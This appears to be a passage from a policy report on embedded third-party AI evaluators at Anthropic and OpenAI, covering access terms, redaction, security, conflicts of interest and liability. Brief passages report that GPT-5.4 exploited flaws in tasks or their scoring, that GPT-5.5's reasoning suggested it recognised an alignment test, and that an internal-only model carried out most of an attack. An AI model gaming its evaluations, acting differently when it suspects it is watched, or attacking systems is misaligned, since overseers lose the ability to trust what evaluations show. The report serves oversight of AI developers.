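In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

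OpenAI's four assessors, whose pilot began a month later, work under more restrictive terms. OpenAI gives each assessor a defined subject and chooses which models, data and documents the assessor can see. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of what the company and the assessors announced.

| Assessor and host | Scope | Place and time | Publication | Redaction |
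|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with broad internal access | Anthropic's offices, from October 2026 | METR publishes its results without a veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions; METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Inside OpenAI; six people for four months | Two public reports | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
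| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitoring is planned | OpenAI's secure on-site environment | Independent | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | OpenAI's offices; six weeks from early December | Public report, but no results about internal-only models | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; a board committee gets the full version |
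| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Inside OpenAI | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers | As for METR at OpenAI |

Transluce gives the clearest account of its terms. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member, provides their devices, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it plans to publish every request it made and whether OpenAI agreed.

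Transluce's terms ban publishing results about internal-only models, which is a serious limitation. An internal-only research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem. An assessor who found similar behaviour under these terms could tell the board committee but not the public.

Apollo Research's terms allow its staff to talk to OpenAI's employees, but to publish what they learn only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from reports based on gossip or a misunderstanding, but an employee's account of a suppressed warning might stay private if no document supported it. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

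### What changes when evaluators move in

Working on the developer's systems removes several of the weaknesses described in earlier sections. The evaluator no longer needs to keep an API key or transcripts on its own machines. The developer can close an account the day an assignment ends and monitor the network directly. Because one organisation sets up the whole test environment, a misunderstanding like the one that left Irregular's machines online is less likely.

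The arrangement also creates new insiders, because evaluators who attend meetings and read internal documents learn things that limits on outgoing data can't contain. METR now has staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so evaluators could now unintentionally carry know-how between competitors. METR could reduce this risk by assigning separate teams that don't discuss their work with each other. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which address the related risk that an assessor moves to a rival.

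If a developer followed RAND's strictest advisers and limited access to the weights to a few dozen people, giving six evaluators the same access would noticeably enlarge that group, even if six people would be a small addition to the company's staff. Most of the evaluators' work doesn't require that access.

Evaluators who work on the developer's laptops become more dependent on the developer. They see what it chooses to show them, and its refusal of a request can end a line of inquiry. The developer may be able to log which files they open and use the logs to prepare its answers in advance, so the contract should limit who can read the logs and for what purpose. An evaluator who spends months among friendly staff may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

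Financial ties add to this dependence. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it also uses Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI and so has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

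Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. The work may be useful to OpenAI's researchers, but the public has less reason to treat it as an independent check.

### The dispute over access

Developers argue that some of what evaluators want to see could help criminals or competitors. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it can't share publicly. The argument concerns public safety as well as commercial interests, because a leaked technique could let a less careful company build a dangerous model sooner. A developer also can't undo a leak, whereas it can repeat an inadequate evaluation.

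A developer can share a secret with an auditor without making it public, just as accountants and bank examiners routinely see confidential records. Excluding evaluators also harms security, because they find weaknesses that the developer missed. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. There is no public case of a safety evaluator leaking a developer's weights or training secrets, but this is only mildly reassuring because so few evaluators have had deep access.

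Evaluators and researchers worry that developers will use security as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found companies differed widely, with some giving outsiders almost no access to non-public models. If similar companies face similar threats, security alone is unlikely to explain these differences. A weak audit can also do harm by persuading customers and officials that someone has checked a product properly.

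OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example of how a shallow test can mislead. METR's first results for GPT-5.4 suggested that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People who reviewed the runs found that the model had exploited flaws in some tasks or their scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to block its release. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control version. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this reason for caution.

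Developers can fairly answer that access does not guarantee a good audit. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reports. An unskilled evaluator with full access could expose secrets and still reach the wrong conclusion. This is a good reason to choose evaluators carefully, but it doesn't justify giving skilled evaluators too little access.

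Evaluators can test a security objection by asking the developer which asset is at risk, who might steal it and what control would be enough. Suppose an auditor asks for a model's activations and the developer fears they would help someone copy the model. The auditor can offer to analyse them on the developer's machines and take away only the conclusions. If the developer refuses and can't name any arrangement it would accept, security is probably not its main concern.

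### When the evidence stays secret

Redaction causes a similar dispute after an audit is finished. METR completed a risk report with four developers in spring 2026 and stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Six months later, METR had much deeper access to Anthropic but could show the public much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

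That reason is plausible, since the report was about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But readers can't check it, and Anthropic benefits commercially from the secrecy. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say where they depended on redacted evidence, and list the types of evidence it could and could not discuss. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might have read the same evidence differently.

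Apollo Research calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to its pilot. This right is the most useful protection in these agreements because it lets the evaluator expose an obstructive developer without revealing any secrets. Every contract should let the evaluator publish what it asked for and did not get. Someone other than the developer should also see the full report. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to an OpenAI committee that is independent of the company's management but belongs to the foundation that oversees the company, so a regulator would be a better recipient.

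Developers also want time to fix problems before an evaluator reveals them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among seven principles that OpenAI published in September. Researchers who find software flaws normally allow this time, because publishing early would help attackers. A fixed maximum, such as the Code's 30 business days, stops the developer from using repairs to delay publication indefinitely. Findings that wouldn't help attackers, such as a missed safety deadline, don't need the same delay.

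NPR reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Sam Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will show whether the restrictions were an initial precaution or are permanent.

### Who checks the auditor

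A developer usually wants evidence that an evaluator's security is adequate before giving it access. Many companies rely on one of two general schemes. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines an organisation's security controls, either on one date or over several months. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an organisation has a system for managing information security. Both can reveal basic neglect, such as accounts left open after staff leave.

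Neither shows that an organisation could withstand a skilled attacker. The organisation helps decide which systems the review covers, and a sample of past records may miss a mistake made last week. The American retailer Target passed a review against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within three months, attackers had used credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter Target's network and steal about 40 million customers' card numbers. The certificate may still have been accurate about what the reviewers checked.

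A developer should therefore ask about the specific evaluation as well as the certificate. It can check where the evaluator will store transcripts, which software will run where the keys are kept, and whether anyone has tested the sandbox for an open connection. Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. A shared assessment would save time, because if each developer writes its own, an evaluator that works with five companies may have to answer five questionnaires about the same systems.

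The quality of audits needs checking as well as their security. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several tiers of accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. An AI version could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also recommends rules to stop developers shopping for a lenient auditor. Until such a body exists, evaluators can at least disclose their working conditions in a standard form. Transluce will do this using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

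### Notice, liability and cost

An evaluator that suffers a breach should tell the affected developers within a day, even if it doesn't yet know what the intruders took. Under the EU Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, to the authorities. AISI told OpenAI about its July 2026 incident six days after noticing it. If an evaluator took that long to report a stolen model and the developer then took its full five days, the authorities would learn of the theft 11 days after the evaluator noticed it. Developers should also notify evaluators, because a developer may discover a fault in an evaluator's environment first, as Anthropic did with Irregular's.

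Liability is harder to arrange fairly. A developer might want the evaluator to pay for any harm it causes, but a small non-profit could never cover the loss of a frontier model. Unlimited liability would drive away careful evaluators, and the developer still couldn't collect the money. A contract could instead cap liability for honest mistakes at what the evaluator's insurance covers and leave it uncapped for deliberate misuse.

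The contract should also settle who pays if the tested model harms someone outside the agreement. After an incident like those at Irregular, the developer and the company that built the test environment could each reasonably blame the other. They can agree to divide the cost according to what each controls, but their agreement does not stop the victim from suing both.

Hurel and colleagues suggest liability waivers or safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action over good-faith work. *Frontier AI Auditing* would limit this protection to researchers who follow established good practice, so that victims of careless testing can still hold someone responsible. That condition is reasonable if the required practices are affordable.

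Fixed security costs weigh most on small evaluators. If certification, insurance and part of an engineer's time cost $150,000 a year, that is 5% of a $3 million budget but 30% of a $500,000 one. The smaller organisation might have to give up one of its few researchers. Strict requirements could therefore leave the field to large consultancies, which have more money but also more business with the companies they audit.

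Developers can avoid much of this by matching the security requirements to the level of access. Someone testing a released model through an ordinary account needs little more than a separate, limited key and sensible login security. An evaluator that receives an unreleased model without safeguards needs live monitoring and a tested sandbox. If the developer supplies the secure machines, as OpenAI does for Transluce, the evaluator doesn't have to buy them. A government institute could also supply them to small evaluators, without making them depend on the company they are testing.
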